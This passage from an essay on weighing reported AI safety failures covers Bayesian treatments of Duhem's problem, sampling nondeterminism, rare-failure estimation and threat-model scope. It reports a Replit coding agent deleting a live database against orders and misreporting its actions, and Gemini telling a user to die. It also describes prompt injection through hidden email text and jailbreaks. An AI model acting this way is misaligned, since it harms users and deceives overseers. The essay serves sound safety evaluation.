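| h true, a false | 0.36 | 1 | 0.897 | 1 | 0.783 |
| h false, a true | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 1 | 0.130 |
| h false, a false | 0.04 | 1 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.087 |

The two cases differ only in the third row, where h is false but the assumption is true. Doubt about Newton's theory rose from 10 percent to just over 10 percent, while doubt about the safety claim rose from 10 percent to 22 percent. The contrast is greater when the priors are reversed, so that h starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9. Newton's theory then falls to 0.56 and the safety claim to 0.13.

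Dorling thought that theories in the social sciences are usually in this weaker position. Karl Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism, but they rose. Nearly every rival theory had led people to expect a rise, so Marx's followers could not blame an auxiliary assumption as easily as the astronomers had.

The figure of 0.78 depends on the likelihoods as much as on the priors. Suppose an assistant disposed to leak does so only once in a thousand conversations, and the tester tried a hundred. The chance of seeing at least one leak is then about 10 percent. If a missing system prompt would have made a leak certain, the probability of the safety claim falls only to about 0.89, a drop nearly as small as the one for Newton's theory. A rare fault does not explain well a failure that appeared so quickly, so the supplier has some reason to suspect the test.

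The likelihoods can also lower the claim's probability. Suppose the supplier's only excuse is that the test was unrealistic. If a well-behaved assistant would leak in one unrealistic test out of ten, and a badly behaved one would leak in any test, the odds of the claim fall to 9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.36, a probability of about 0.26. This quantifies Laudan's distinction between an excuse that is merely compatible with the evidence and one that leads us to expect it.

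### Repeated failures and several small doubts

Now suppose that a second tester reports a leak, and the supplier says that this tester used an outdated version. A third reports another, and the supplier says that the log is forged. Each excuse denies a new assumption with a prior of 0.6. If these assumptions are independent of one another and of the claim, and the leaks are as likely as before under every surviving combination, each failure multiplies the odds by 0.4:

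9 → 3.6 → 1.44 → 0.576

The probability of the claim falls from 0.9 to about 0.78, then 0.59, then 0.37. Each excuse was as plausible as the one before, but accepting all three means believing that three separate things went wrong. The simpler explanation is that the assistant leaks.

The result is very different if all three failures have the same cause. If all the testers had downloaded the same copy without the system prompt, one false assumption would account for every leak. The odds on the claim would be multiplied by 0.4 only once, and its probability would stay at 0.78 however many leaks the testers found with that copy. The bank should therefore check whether the three reports share a cause before counting them as separate evidence.

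When each failure has a separate excuse, later failures also change how we should interpret earlier ones. The probability that the first tester had run the whole service was 0.13 after the first leak, but it rises to 0.38 after the third. The later leaks make it more likely that the assistant itself leaks, which would explain the first log without any mistake by the tester.

Dorling gives an example of this from physics. Richard Holt's experiment contradicted quantum theory, and then John Clauser's, with a slightly different apparatus, supported it. Dorling supposes that both men initially gave quantum theory a 45 percent chance of being true, and gave Holt's apparatus an 80 percent chance of being reliable but Clauser's only 50 percent. Holt's result lowers the probability of quantum theory to 14 percent. Clauser's preliminary result, which had a 1 percent chance of being a fluke, raises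 it to 89 percent and lowers confidence in Holt's apparatus to about 7 percent. Clauser's result outweighs Holt's, even though Clauser's apparatus was trusted less, because an insensitive apparatus can easily hide the correlations that quantum theory predicts but will rarely create them.

The bank's log is similar. A careless test can easily miss a leak, but a forger would have only one chance in ten thousand of guessing the last four digits of a real account. If the log contains the correct digits and the tester had no other way to see them, forgery is a weak defence of the safety claim, even if it was plausible before anyone checked.

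Each failure so far has had one doubtful assumption, but in practice people have small doubts about several at once. Suppose that nobody questions the log, and that the bank gives a probability of 0.9 to each of the other four assumptions: that the email was in scope, that the disclosure was harmful, that the setup was realistic enough, and that the tester tested the right thing. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66, so there is a 34 percent chance that at least one is false. Suppose also that the leak would be as likely with any of them false as it would be with a badly behaved assistant. The odds of the claim then fall from 9 to about 3.1, which is a probability of 0.76. If only one of the assumptions were in doubt, the probability would fall to 0.47.

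Someone can thus think each assumption is very probably true and still have good reason to keep believing the claim. Whether the assumptions protect the claim this much depends on how the doubts about them are related. If the four assumptions are always true or false together, the probability that all are true is 0.9, and the extra three add no protection. If no two of them are ever false together, the probability is only 0.6. The calculation also treats every excuse as fully predicting the leak, but a vague complaint about realism doesn't predict it that well.

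### Strevens's formula

These calculations need an estimate of how likely the failure is if the claim is false, and for a scientific theory that means considering every rival, including those nobody has thought of. Michael Strevens (2001), in *A Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, proposed a way around this. He pointed out that evidence can affect h by refuting h and a together, and can also affect it by other routes, for instance because one of h's rivals happened to predict it. Duhem's problem, in his view, concerns only the effect of the refutation, so he isolated that effect by asking what we should believe if all we learned was that h and a are not both true. With Q(h) for the new probability of h, the answer is

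Q(h) = P(h)(1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h)P(h))

The numerator is the prior probability that h is true and a is false. The denominator is the prior probability that they are not both true. The formula doesn't require an estimate of how well the rivals do. It also doesn't require h and a to be independent, because it uses P(a|h), the probability of the assumption if the claim is true. It implies that the probability of h always falls, and that the fall is smaller the more probable h was beforehand and larger the more probable a was.

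With 0.9 and 0.6, the formula gives 0.36/0.46, or 0.78, for both the bank's assistant and Newton's theory. Dorling's full calculation gave 0.897 for Newton's theory. Dorling's figure is higher because it also reflects the poor performance of Newton's rivals, which Strevens deliberately left out as a separate matter.

In *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited*, Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman (2005) replied that this idealization is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies Duhem's problem. Real evidence is a particular observation, such as a rate of acceleration or an email containing a balance, and never only the fact that h and a are not both true. Strevens's formula gives the correct posterior for that observation only if the observation was exactly as likely with h true and a false as with h false. The moon's acceleration did not meet this condition. A leak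 by the assistant may come close to meeting it, when the log is about equally likely under the excuse and under a disposition to leak, but someone has to check that in each case, which requires the estimate that Strevens hoped to avoid.

### When it is rational to protect a belief

*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) uses Strevens's formula to argue that a perfectly rational person would keep a belief despite contrary evidence under certain conditions. The person's prior for the central belief must be strong, and high compared with their confidence in the auxiliary assumption. Some possible replacements for that assumption must also make the surprising evidence very likely. Psychologists often attribute this persistence to motivated reasoning instead, in which people believe what they want to.

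Gershman derives this last condition from two features of how people seem to think. They expect only a few of the possible auxiliary hypotheses to be at all probable, which he calls sparsity, and they expect causes to produce their effects almost always, which he calls determinism. Once the surprise has happened, it eliminates the replacements that did not predict it, so those that remain may look as if someone had invented them to save the belief. In this framework, an "ad hoc" hypothesis is just one with a low prior that makes the evidence very likely.

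In one experiment he describes, people played prospectors choosing between two mines. Some were told that a tycoon would occasionally replace the contents of a mine with gold, and others that a bandit would occasionally replace them with rocks. The players didn't know when this happened. A prospector who finds rocks can blame the bandit but not the tycoon, so a rational player should learn more from rocks in the tycoon's game. The players adjusted in this direction, though they were too optimistic overall.

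Gershman acknowledges that motivated reasoning could explain much of the same behavior, and he leaves open whether people really are rational in this way. The rational mechanism can also protect absurd beliefs. His example is conspiracy theories, in which each weak hypothesis needs another to support it, and people dismiss evidence against the theory by distrusting the source.

The important condition for the supplier is the strong prior. If the assistant has handled a million real emails and independent auditors have found no leak, the supplier may reasonably suspect the test first. A supplier that has only its confidence in its engineers to go on can put the same 0.9 into the formula and get the same 0.78. The calculation is correct in both cases, but the second supplier had no good reason to start at 0.9.

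### Mayo's objection

Mayo (1996) makes a similar complaint in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calling Dorling's calculation a "homework problem" in which the astronomers' verdict is already known and the student has to find priors that produce it. If we swap the numbers assigned to the theory and the assumption, then by the same theorem the blame falls on the theory. So a Bayesian can reconstruct either verdict, and the calculation doesn't show which one the evidence supported. We still have to justify the probabilities, which is Duhem's problem in another form.

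Some of Dorling's figures are hard to justify. A prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves only 0.1 for all its rivals, including those nobody had thought of. The astronomer also has to say how likely the moon's acceleration would have seemed before anyone had observed it. Dorling could answer that he chose his figures to match what astronomers actually believed, and that his main result holds even when the figures change a lot. Mayo allows that the figures may describe the astronomers' beliefs correctly, but she asks whether those beliefs were warranted.

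Mayo also thinks that Dorling's calculation makes the astronomer too confident in blaming the assumption. The astronomer becomes almost certain that it was false, although nobody has studied the tides. Being unable to rule out tidal friction is not positive evidence that it caused the discrepancy. Mayo would say only that the discrepancy had not yet shown Newton to be wrong.

*Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (Mayo, 1997) further develops her alternative, which is to test each assumption separately. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and would very probably have agreed less well if the hypothesis were false. Duhem had compared the physicist to a doctor who can't take the patient apart. Mayo replies that the doctor doesn't need to, because a throat swab can detect strep without anyone listing everything else that might be wrong or assigning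 probabilities to it.

Severe tests can also block an excuse. If investigators give the suspected factor every chance to produce the effect and the effect does not appear, they can reject the excuse until its defenders find better evidence for it. If the supplier blames the missing system prompt, but a copy without the prompt never leaks in a hundred tries, the missing prompt probably didn't cause the original leak. Anthropic's experiments with edited transcripts of the Claude break-ins similarly cast doubt on the company's first explanation.

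Mayo's example is the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight. One telescope's results disagreed with Einstein's prediction, and Arthur Eddington, who favored Einstein, blamed a distorted mirror. His enthusiasm for the theory only made Newton's supporters more suspicious. The case against the mirror rested instead on a detailed analysis of the data, which people could assess whatever they thought of Einstein's theory.

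Mayo's approach is clearly better advice on what to do after a failure than working out one's degrees of belief and stopping there. But the supplier and the bank may have to decide whether to keep the assistant running before the tests are finished, and some assumptions, such as what an outside tester did on a machine since wiped, may never get a severe test. They then have to act on uncertain assumptions, and the Bayesian calculation at least keeps them from counting the same doubt twice or ignoring how several doubts add up. The two methods can also be used together. If the tester's saved configuration contains the system prompt, and this raises the probability that the tester ran the whole service from 0.6 to 0.99, the probability of the safety claim falls to about 0.08 instead of 0.78.

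### A developer and a critic

Suppose that a model's developer gives its safety claim a prior of 0.99 and a critic gives it 0.5. Both give the auxiliary assumption 0.6, and both accept that the failure is equally likely under each of the three surviving combinations. After one failure, the developer's odds on the claim fall from 99 to 39.6, which leaves the developer 97.5 percent sure of it. The critic's odds fall from 1 to 0.4, or about 29 percent confidence. Both calculated correctly, but they can't use the calculation to determine whose prior was right.

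A developer and a critic may find that they were not discussing the same claim. Dorling noted that whether an astronomer's prior for Newton's theory was 0.6 or 0.9 depended partly on how broadly one understood the theory. If the developer means "in ordinary use" and the critic means "whatever anyone types", they should have different priors, and they need to agree on the scope before they compare numbers.

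If they do mean the same thing, they can still agree on the strength of the evidence. Both multiplied their odds by 0.4 because both think the failure was two and a half times as likely if the claim is false than if it is true. Elliott Sober's *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004) bases its treatment of Duhem's problem on such comparisons. Sober objects, much as Mayo does, that one person's subjective priors give nobody else a reason to blame one hypothesis more than another.

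In Sober's example, a man named Newman tests positive for tuberculosis, but nobody knows which of two test kits he used. In trials, the first kit gave a positive result for 997 of 1,000 people with the disease and 2 of 1,000 without it. For the second, the numbers were 990 and 5. A positive result is therefore about 500 times as likely if Newman has tuberculosis as if he doesn't when the first kit is used, and about 200 times as likely when the second is used. The result is strong evidence that he has the disease, whichever kit he used, but almost no evidence about which kit it was. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require a prior probability for the disease or for the kit. Sober takes this as a counterexample to the view that evidence can never bear differently on a hypothesis and on an auxiliary assumption.

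A developer and a critic can measure some of their likelihoods too, for example by counting how often a copy without its system prompt leaks. But if they don't know whether the tester left the prompt out, how much the failure counts against the safety claim still depends on how probable they think that omission is. This may be what they really disagree about. A critic who is 95 percent sure the tester included the prompt will multiply the odds of the safety claim by 0.05, while a developer who is 60 percent sure will multiply them by 0.4. They can often settle this difference by checking the tester's records, which they can't do with their general opinions of the model.

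Checking the assumption also does more to persuade the developer than collecting more doubtful failures. If the records raise its probability to 0.99 for both of them, one failure multiplies the odds on the claim by 0.01. The developer's odds then fall from 99 to 1 in favor of the claim to about even. Without the records, the same change would take five failures, each with a separate excuse as plausible as the first.

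## Did it really happen? Screenshots, random sampling and failures that do not repeat

The bank's supplier can check the log about "Test Customer 1" by sending the daughter's email to the assistant again. Suppose an engineer sends it a hundred times and the assistant refuses every time. Language models often give different outputs for the same input, so failing to reproduce the leak isn't enough to conclude that the log is probably a forgery. With most software that would be a reasonable inference, because a program usually gives the same output for the same input.

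### How a language model chooses its words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats. One unlikely draw can change everything after it. If the assistant's reply happens to begin "Your father's balance", it will probably go on to state the balance.

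A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose only two tokens have any real chance of being chosen, with probabilities of 90 percent and 10 percent at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the less likely token's probability falls to about 1 percent, and at 2 it rises to 25 percent. The formula never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, although many services discard the least likely tokens before drawing one.

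At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. The same input should then always give the same output, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines found that outputs vary mainly because of changes in how busy the server is, whereas engineers had often blamed parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service. The batch size changes the order of the additions,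 which changes the scores very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores highest.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers made the order of the additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

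A user who received one of the eight "New York City" answers could easily have failed to get it again, even with the randomness supposedly switched off. If each new attempt had the same 0.8 percent chance of producing that answer, there would be about a 45 percent chance of not seeing it in a hundred attempts.

### Why one authentic output is enough

When someone reports a failure, investigators can ask whether the record is authentic, whether they can reproduce the output, and how often the system produces it. People who dispute AI failures often confuse these questions, but only the first bears directly on a universal claim. If the assistant really sent the father's balance once, and the other four assumptions hold, then the claim that it never discloses account details is false, even if it never discloses them again.

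Popper's demand for an effect that others can reproduce, or at least check, has to be applied carefully to AI models. In physics, a law normally implies that the same conditions will produce the same effect, so a counterexample that nobody can repeat is probably a mistake. But a model that picks its words at random can produce a real failure that does not recur in a hundred attempts, so investigators have to check the record of the original failure.

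Failing to reproduce an output can still be evidence of forgery, but its strength depends on how often the output would appear if the log were genuine. Suppose that, if the log is genuine, the assistant leaks one time in ten when it receives this email. The probability of a hundred refusals in a row would then be about 3 in 100,000, so either the log is forged or something has changed since the test. But if the assistant would leak only one time in 10,000, that probability would be 99 percent. The refusals would be almost as likely with a genuine log as with a forged one, so they should hardly change anyone's opinion of it.

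A failure this rare would be suspicious if a tester reported it after sending only one email, but much less so if one of the assistant's many ordinary users reported it, because people share the strangest replies they get and ignore the rest. In a billion conversations, a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will happen about 100,000 times, so users will post genuine screenshots of failures that the developer's engineers can't reproduce.

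### What a clean set of reruns rules out

If a failure has probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures, statisticians often set this probability to 5 percent and solve for p. The answer is approximately 3/n, so the method is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who may conclude from reports of operations with no complications that there is no risk. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30.

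| Reruns without a failure | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 failure | Upper limit on the rate (rule of three) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.01% |

So the assistant could still leak in up to 3 percent of such cases, despite the hundred refusals the engineer saw. This limit applies only to that email, sent to the same version of the assistant with the same settings.

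Even a fairly large test may provide little evidence about rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 harmful prompts in which the model never gives a harmful answer. This result is 0.77 times as likely if the model's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 as if it is 1 in 2,000, so it barely helps to distinguish the two rates. Kaur separately considers whether a model can produce a harmful output at all. A reproduced failure is strong evidence that it can, provided the test seldom reports failures that didn't happen. When failures are rare, a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't, because a model that can fail is nearly as likely to produce one as a model that can't.

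### Measuring rare failures directly

Developers can learn more by asking a model the same question many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one answer per request at temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so some of the rarest apparent failures may be the judge's mistakes.

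Taking a few more samples and going with the majority can still miss a rare failure. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 answers 92.5 percent of the time, and that using three answers raised this to 95 percent. But a prompt that produces one harmful answer in 20 counts as safe by majority vote, even though that one answer refutes a claim that the model never produces harmful answers.

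Drawing 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more common, drew k answers from this unsafe version, and corrected for the alteration:

estimated probability = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p is the probability that the original model gives this answer, and q is the probability that the unsafe version does. An answer that the unsafe version gives a thousand times as often as the original is given a weight of one thousandth. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But it requires altering the model's internals, which an outside tester can't do with a model available only through its developer's service. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language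 Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids building an unsafe version. It samples from the original model and periodically shifts effort toward partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the failure.

Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An engineer who retypes the daughter's email from memory may therefore measure a failure rate that doesn't apply to the original wording.

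In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query can have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 even if every answer so far has been a refusal. After a mathematical transformation, the highest probabilities in a set of queries rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it to a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of the misuse cases.

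Forecasts of this kind could give a developer reason to take an unrepeatable screenshot seriously. But the sets in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the tests, while a popular service handles billions of queries. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same source as real ones, but people trying to break a model will change their queries when they fail.

### AI Overviews: real errors among forged screenshots

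In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results for users in the United States. Within days, people were posting screenshots of absurd answers. One overview recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. Another told users to eat at least one rock a day, which came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. A third screenshot showed Google suggesting that a depressed person jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. The New York Times' *Google’s A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) initially treated the bridge answer as real, but the newspaper then issued a correction because a Google spokeswoman had said it was fake.

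Google's public explanation, *AI Overviews*, confirmed that the rock and glue answers were real. It also described "a very large number of faked screenshots" and said that dangerous answers about depression, smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars had never appeared. This was probably true, since people had a motive to invent shocking examples and anyone can edit an image. But the evidence was in Google's own records, and the newspaper's correction relied on Google's word.

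Google advised people who saw such screenshots to "do a search themselves to check". Finding the same answer would have been good evidence that the screenshot was real, but not finding it would have meant little, because Google had just made more than a dozen changes to the system, some of them to stop overviews from appearing for certain searches. The overviews also varied without any announced change. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested AI Overviews for image searches in 2025, it found that they changed even when it repeated the same search (*Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*).

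A Google spokeswoman told The New York Times that some examples either "were doctored" or were ones "that we couldn't reproduce". A doctored screenshot is not evidence against Google, but an answer that Google couldn't reproduce may still have been real. It may have appeared only once, or Google may have already fixed it.

Google also said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. That rate would not support a claim that dangerous answers never appear, and it excludes answers that are wrong without breaking a policy. Wrong answers are far more common; the Miami Herald cites a later analysis in which AI Overviews were accurate about nine times out of ten.

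### The Gemini message

A failure in November 2024 was much better documented. Google's chatbot Gemini sent a threatening message to Vidhay Reddy, a Michigan student who had been asking for help with homework about the problems of aging adults. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quotes the reply, which called him "a burden on society" and ended by asking him to die.

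A screenshot of this would have looked at least as suspicious as the one about the Golden Gate Bridge. But Gemini lets users create a link to a conversation, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, records one for this case. Others could open the link and read the whole exchange on Google's own website. Google did not dispute the message, and told CBS News that it was nonsensical and violated the company's policies.

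The link showed that the message was real, but people still argued about what had caused it. Some users suspected that Reddy had planted hidden instructions or otherwise manipulated the chatbot. Reddy said he had done nothing to provoke it, and Google did not answer CBS News's questions about whether such manipulation was possible. If he had manipulated it, the message would still be real, and the dispute would be about whether the safety claim covered his input.

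Google also said that this seemed to be "an isolated incident specific to this conversation", according to Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*. Some outsiders had already begun to test that by continuing the shared conversation. *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, relays social media posts by people who did this and received similar messages. One of them wrote that this happened fairly often if the user's message ended with an extra space, and that it stopped after a short wait or on a different account. These posts are weak evidence, but they fit what Angell and colleagues found about small changes in wording. Someone who started a new conversation and typed the homework question without the space might have concluded that the failure could not be reproduced.

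Google said that, to protect users, it would no longer let anyone share or continue the conversation. That was a sensible precaution for such a message, but it also took away outsiders' best way to check whether the incident was isolated.

### Rebuilding reported incidents

Failures of AI agents, which use tools to act on a user's behalf, are harder to preserve in a link because they also depend on files, databases and websites. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reports of agent incidents and compared each with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own investigation or the victim's account. They confirmed 168 reports as recorded and another 76 after correcting a detail, usually a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two was a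 headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, a deletion the broadcaster attributed to human error. Outright false reports were rare in this collection, but almost a third of the reports contained an error that could mislead someone trying to repeat the incident.

The researchers then rebuilt 96 of the incidents, some in more than one version. In one of them, from July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer told it to make no changes. According to the report, the cause was a database shared between development work and the live site. The researchers built one copy of the project in which running the software's tests would erase the live data, and another in which the tests used a temporary database. Current models erased the data in about half of their sessions with the first copy and in none of the 15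 sessions with the second.

The researchers reproduced the reported harm in 89 percent of 108 such reconstructions. Agents built on five current models repeated the mistake in 18 to 33 percent of sessions, compared with at most 1 percent in the versions without the suspected cause. The comparison matters because an agent might have caused the same damage for some other reason.

A successful reconstruction makes the original report more believable but doesn't prove it authentic, because a forger could also describe a failure that models are prone to. An unsuccessful reconstruction doesn't refute the report either. The researchers calculate that 15 sessions without harm are still compatible with a failure rate of about 20 percent, and they had to fill in details that the reports left out, such as the model or its system prompt.

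### What a strong record contains

A good record lets someone other than the person who reported the failure confirm that it happened and try to reproduce it under the same conditions. Several parties usually hold parts of the record.

| Part of the record | What it helps to establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Share link | That the service displayed this conversation | The user creates it, but the developer can disable it |
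| Server logs | Whether and when the service sent the output | The developer or the company running the service |
| Full transcript, with system prompt and tool results | What led to the output | The user has the visible messages, and the operator has the rest |
| Model version and active safeguards | Which system produced the output | The developer, and sometimes the operator |
| Sampling settings | How to repeat the attempt | The developer for a consumer chatbot, or the programmer who called the model |

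The table omits screenshots because they establish very little by themselves, though they can show investigators where to look. An agent's own account of its actions is also weak evidence. The Replit agent misreported what it did, so Wang and colleagues used ordinary code to inspect the final state of the files and databases.

The bank depends less on the developer's records than Reddy did, because its own mail server keeps copies of all outgoing messages, and the supplier can't alter those copies. If the reply is on the server, the supplier can no longer call the log a forgery, even if its engineers repeatedly fail to reproduce the reply. If the reply is missing, that counts against the log only to the extent that the server's records are complete and someone has searched them properly.

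Logs are also of little use if the company deletes them before anyone reports the failure. *FLARE-AI* (2026) found that many researchers who look for flaws in AI systems did not know about existing ways to report them, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the 12 reporting channels it compared, 9 allowed public disclosure but only 3 allowed anonymous reports. An anonymous tester can still supply the exact time and full text of the conversation, which are often enough for the developer to find the log entry without reproducing the failure.

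## Was the input in scope? Jailbreaks, misuse and privileged access

Suppose the bank's mail server confirms that the assistant sent the father's balance. The supplier can accept this but reply that the claim never covered emails with hidden instructions. This reply denies A2, the assumption that the input was in scope. Whether it is fair depends on what the supplier said before the leak about who might write to the assistant and what they might try. Security researchers call such a statement a threat model, which sets out what the defender assumes an attacker wants, knows and can do.

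### Image recognition and the stated limit

Researchers in image recognition have argued about scope for more than a decade. By 2013 they had found that a classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, could give the wrong answer after changes too small for most people to notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Many teams then published defenses, and other teams broke most of them.

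No defense can withstand every possible change, because an attacker who may alter every pixel freely can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. The defenders therefore claimed to withstand only changes up to a certain size. If x is the original picture, x′ the altered one, D a measure of the difference between them and ε the limit, the simplest form of the claim is

for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε, the classifier gives the right answer

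*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defense that claims to withstand changes to an image with an L2 size of up to 1.5. L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. An attack refutes the claim only if it stays within that limit. An attack that instead keeps L∞, the largest change to any single pixel, within 0.1 may be worth publishing, but it "is not a break of the defense" if its L2 size is too large.

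In a 28-by-28 grayscale image with brightness from 0 to 1, changing all 784 pixels by 0.09 gives an L2 size of 0.09 × √784, or 2.52. This is larger than the claim covers, so a wrong answer on that image does not refute it. Changing only 200 pixels by 0.09 gives 1.27, which the claim does cover, so a wrong answer would refute it. Supporters and critics of the defense can both do this arithmetic and get the same result.

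Carlini and colleagues warn that without a threat model, a claimed defense is often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". No attack can refute the defenders' claim if they can exclude attacks after seeing them, but if they exclude nothing, anyone can refute it by replacing the image with a different one.

A defender could still choose a threat model so narrow that no real attacker fits it. Security researchers guard against this by assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, which is known as Kerckhoffs's principle. The defender may keep a password or key secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adds that a threat model should avoid unrealistic constraints and at least let the attacker send the model inputs and know its design and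 training method.

The limit ε is unrealistic, since a real attacker has no reason to respect it. Carlini and colleagues admit this, but they think a classifier that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. A failure inside the limit therefore counts against much more than the narrow claim it refutes. But a classifier that withstands small changes may still fail under realistic ones, so success inside the limit supports little more than the narrow claim.

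### Why chatbot claims are vaguer

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the "clean definitions" of image research with the situation for language models. Nobody has a measure of distance between sentences that could set a limit like ε, which bounds how far an attacker may alter an image. Counting changed words would not work, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while translating an email into French changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning.

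Developers therefore tend to describe scope as "ordinary use" or point to their terms of use. Terms of use make a poor threat model because they set rules for users rather than specifying what the system should withstand. Suppose the supplier's terms forbid users to request another person's account details. Anyone who obtains such details by asking has then broken the terms. If breaking the terms puts a request out of scope, no leak of this kind can count against the safety claim.

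### Six kinds of access

To decide whether a failure should count, it helps to ask whether real users or attackers can do what the tester did, and whether the developer's claim excluded it beforehand. The table applies both questions to the bank's assistant, from the easiest kind of access to the most privileged.

| What the tester did | Who could do it to the bank | What the claim would lose by excluding it |
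|---|---|---|
| Asked an ordinary question | Any customer | Nearly everything |
| Kept asking and rephrasing | Any customer with time | Its application to stubborn or upset people |
| Wrote or copied a jailbreak | Anyone who can send an email | Its application to dishonest people |
| Hid instructions in a document | Anyone whose text reaches the assistant | Its use wherever strangers supply text |
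| Fine-tuned the model | Customers offered this service, or anyone who has the weights | Little, if nobody outside the supplier can do it |
| Worked on the weights directly | The supplier's staff, a thief, or anyone if the weights are public | Little, while the weights stay secret |

A failure counts most clearly against a safety claim when an ordinary question triggers it. The supplier's only good argument is then that the claim specifically excluded that kind of input. If the claim covered only emails in English, a leak in reply to a polite question in Welsh doesn't refute it, though such a claim may be too narrow for a bank with customers in Wales.

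Persistence is harder to classify as in or out of scope. A worried daughter might well write twenty times without any of her emails looking like an attack. But persistence also gives a rare failure more chances to happen. If the assistant leaks in reply to one email in 1,000, someone who sends 700 has about an even chance of getting a leak. That leak would refute a supplier's claim that the assistant never leaks, but it would be consistent with a claimed rate of 1 in 1,000 per email.

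A supplier can argue that a jailbreak reveals nothing about honest customers, because the person who wrote it was trying to make the assistant fail. That reply is fair only if the safety claim was limited to honest customers. A claim about preventing fraud, or about refusing to help people build weapons, concerns the very people who will use jailbreaks. Deliberate attacks also find faults that ordinary testing misses. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing a failure that happens once in a billion trials. An attacker searching for that failure may find it in an afternoon, and an honest customer may later run into it by accident.

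The white text in the daughter's email is a prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. Nasr and colleagues distinguish this from a jailbreak, in which the user defies the developer's wishes, because the person who plants the instructions defies the user's wishes. The user has done nothing wrong, which is a strong reason to count the failure. A developer could reasonably exclude prompt injection from scope for a tool that reads only a company's own files, but the bank's assistant reads email from strangers.

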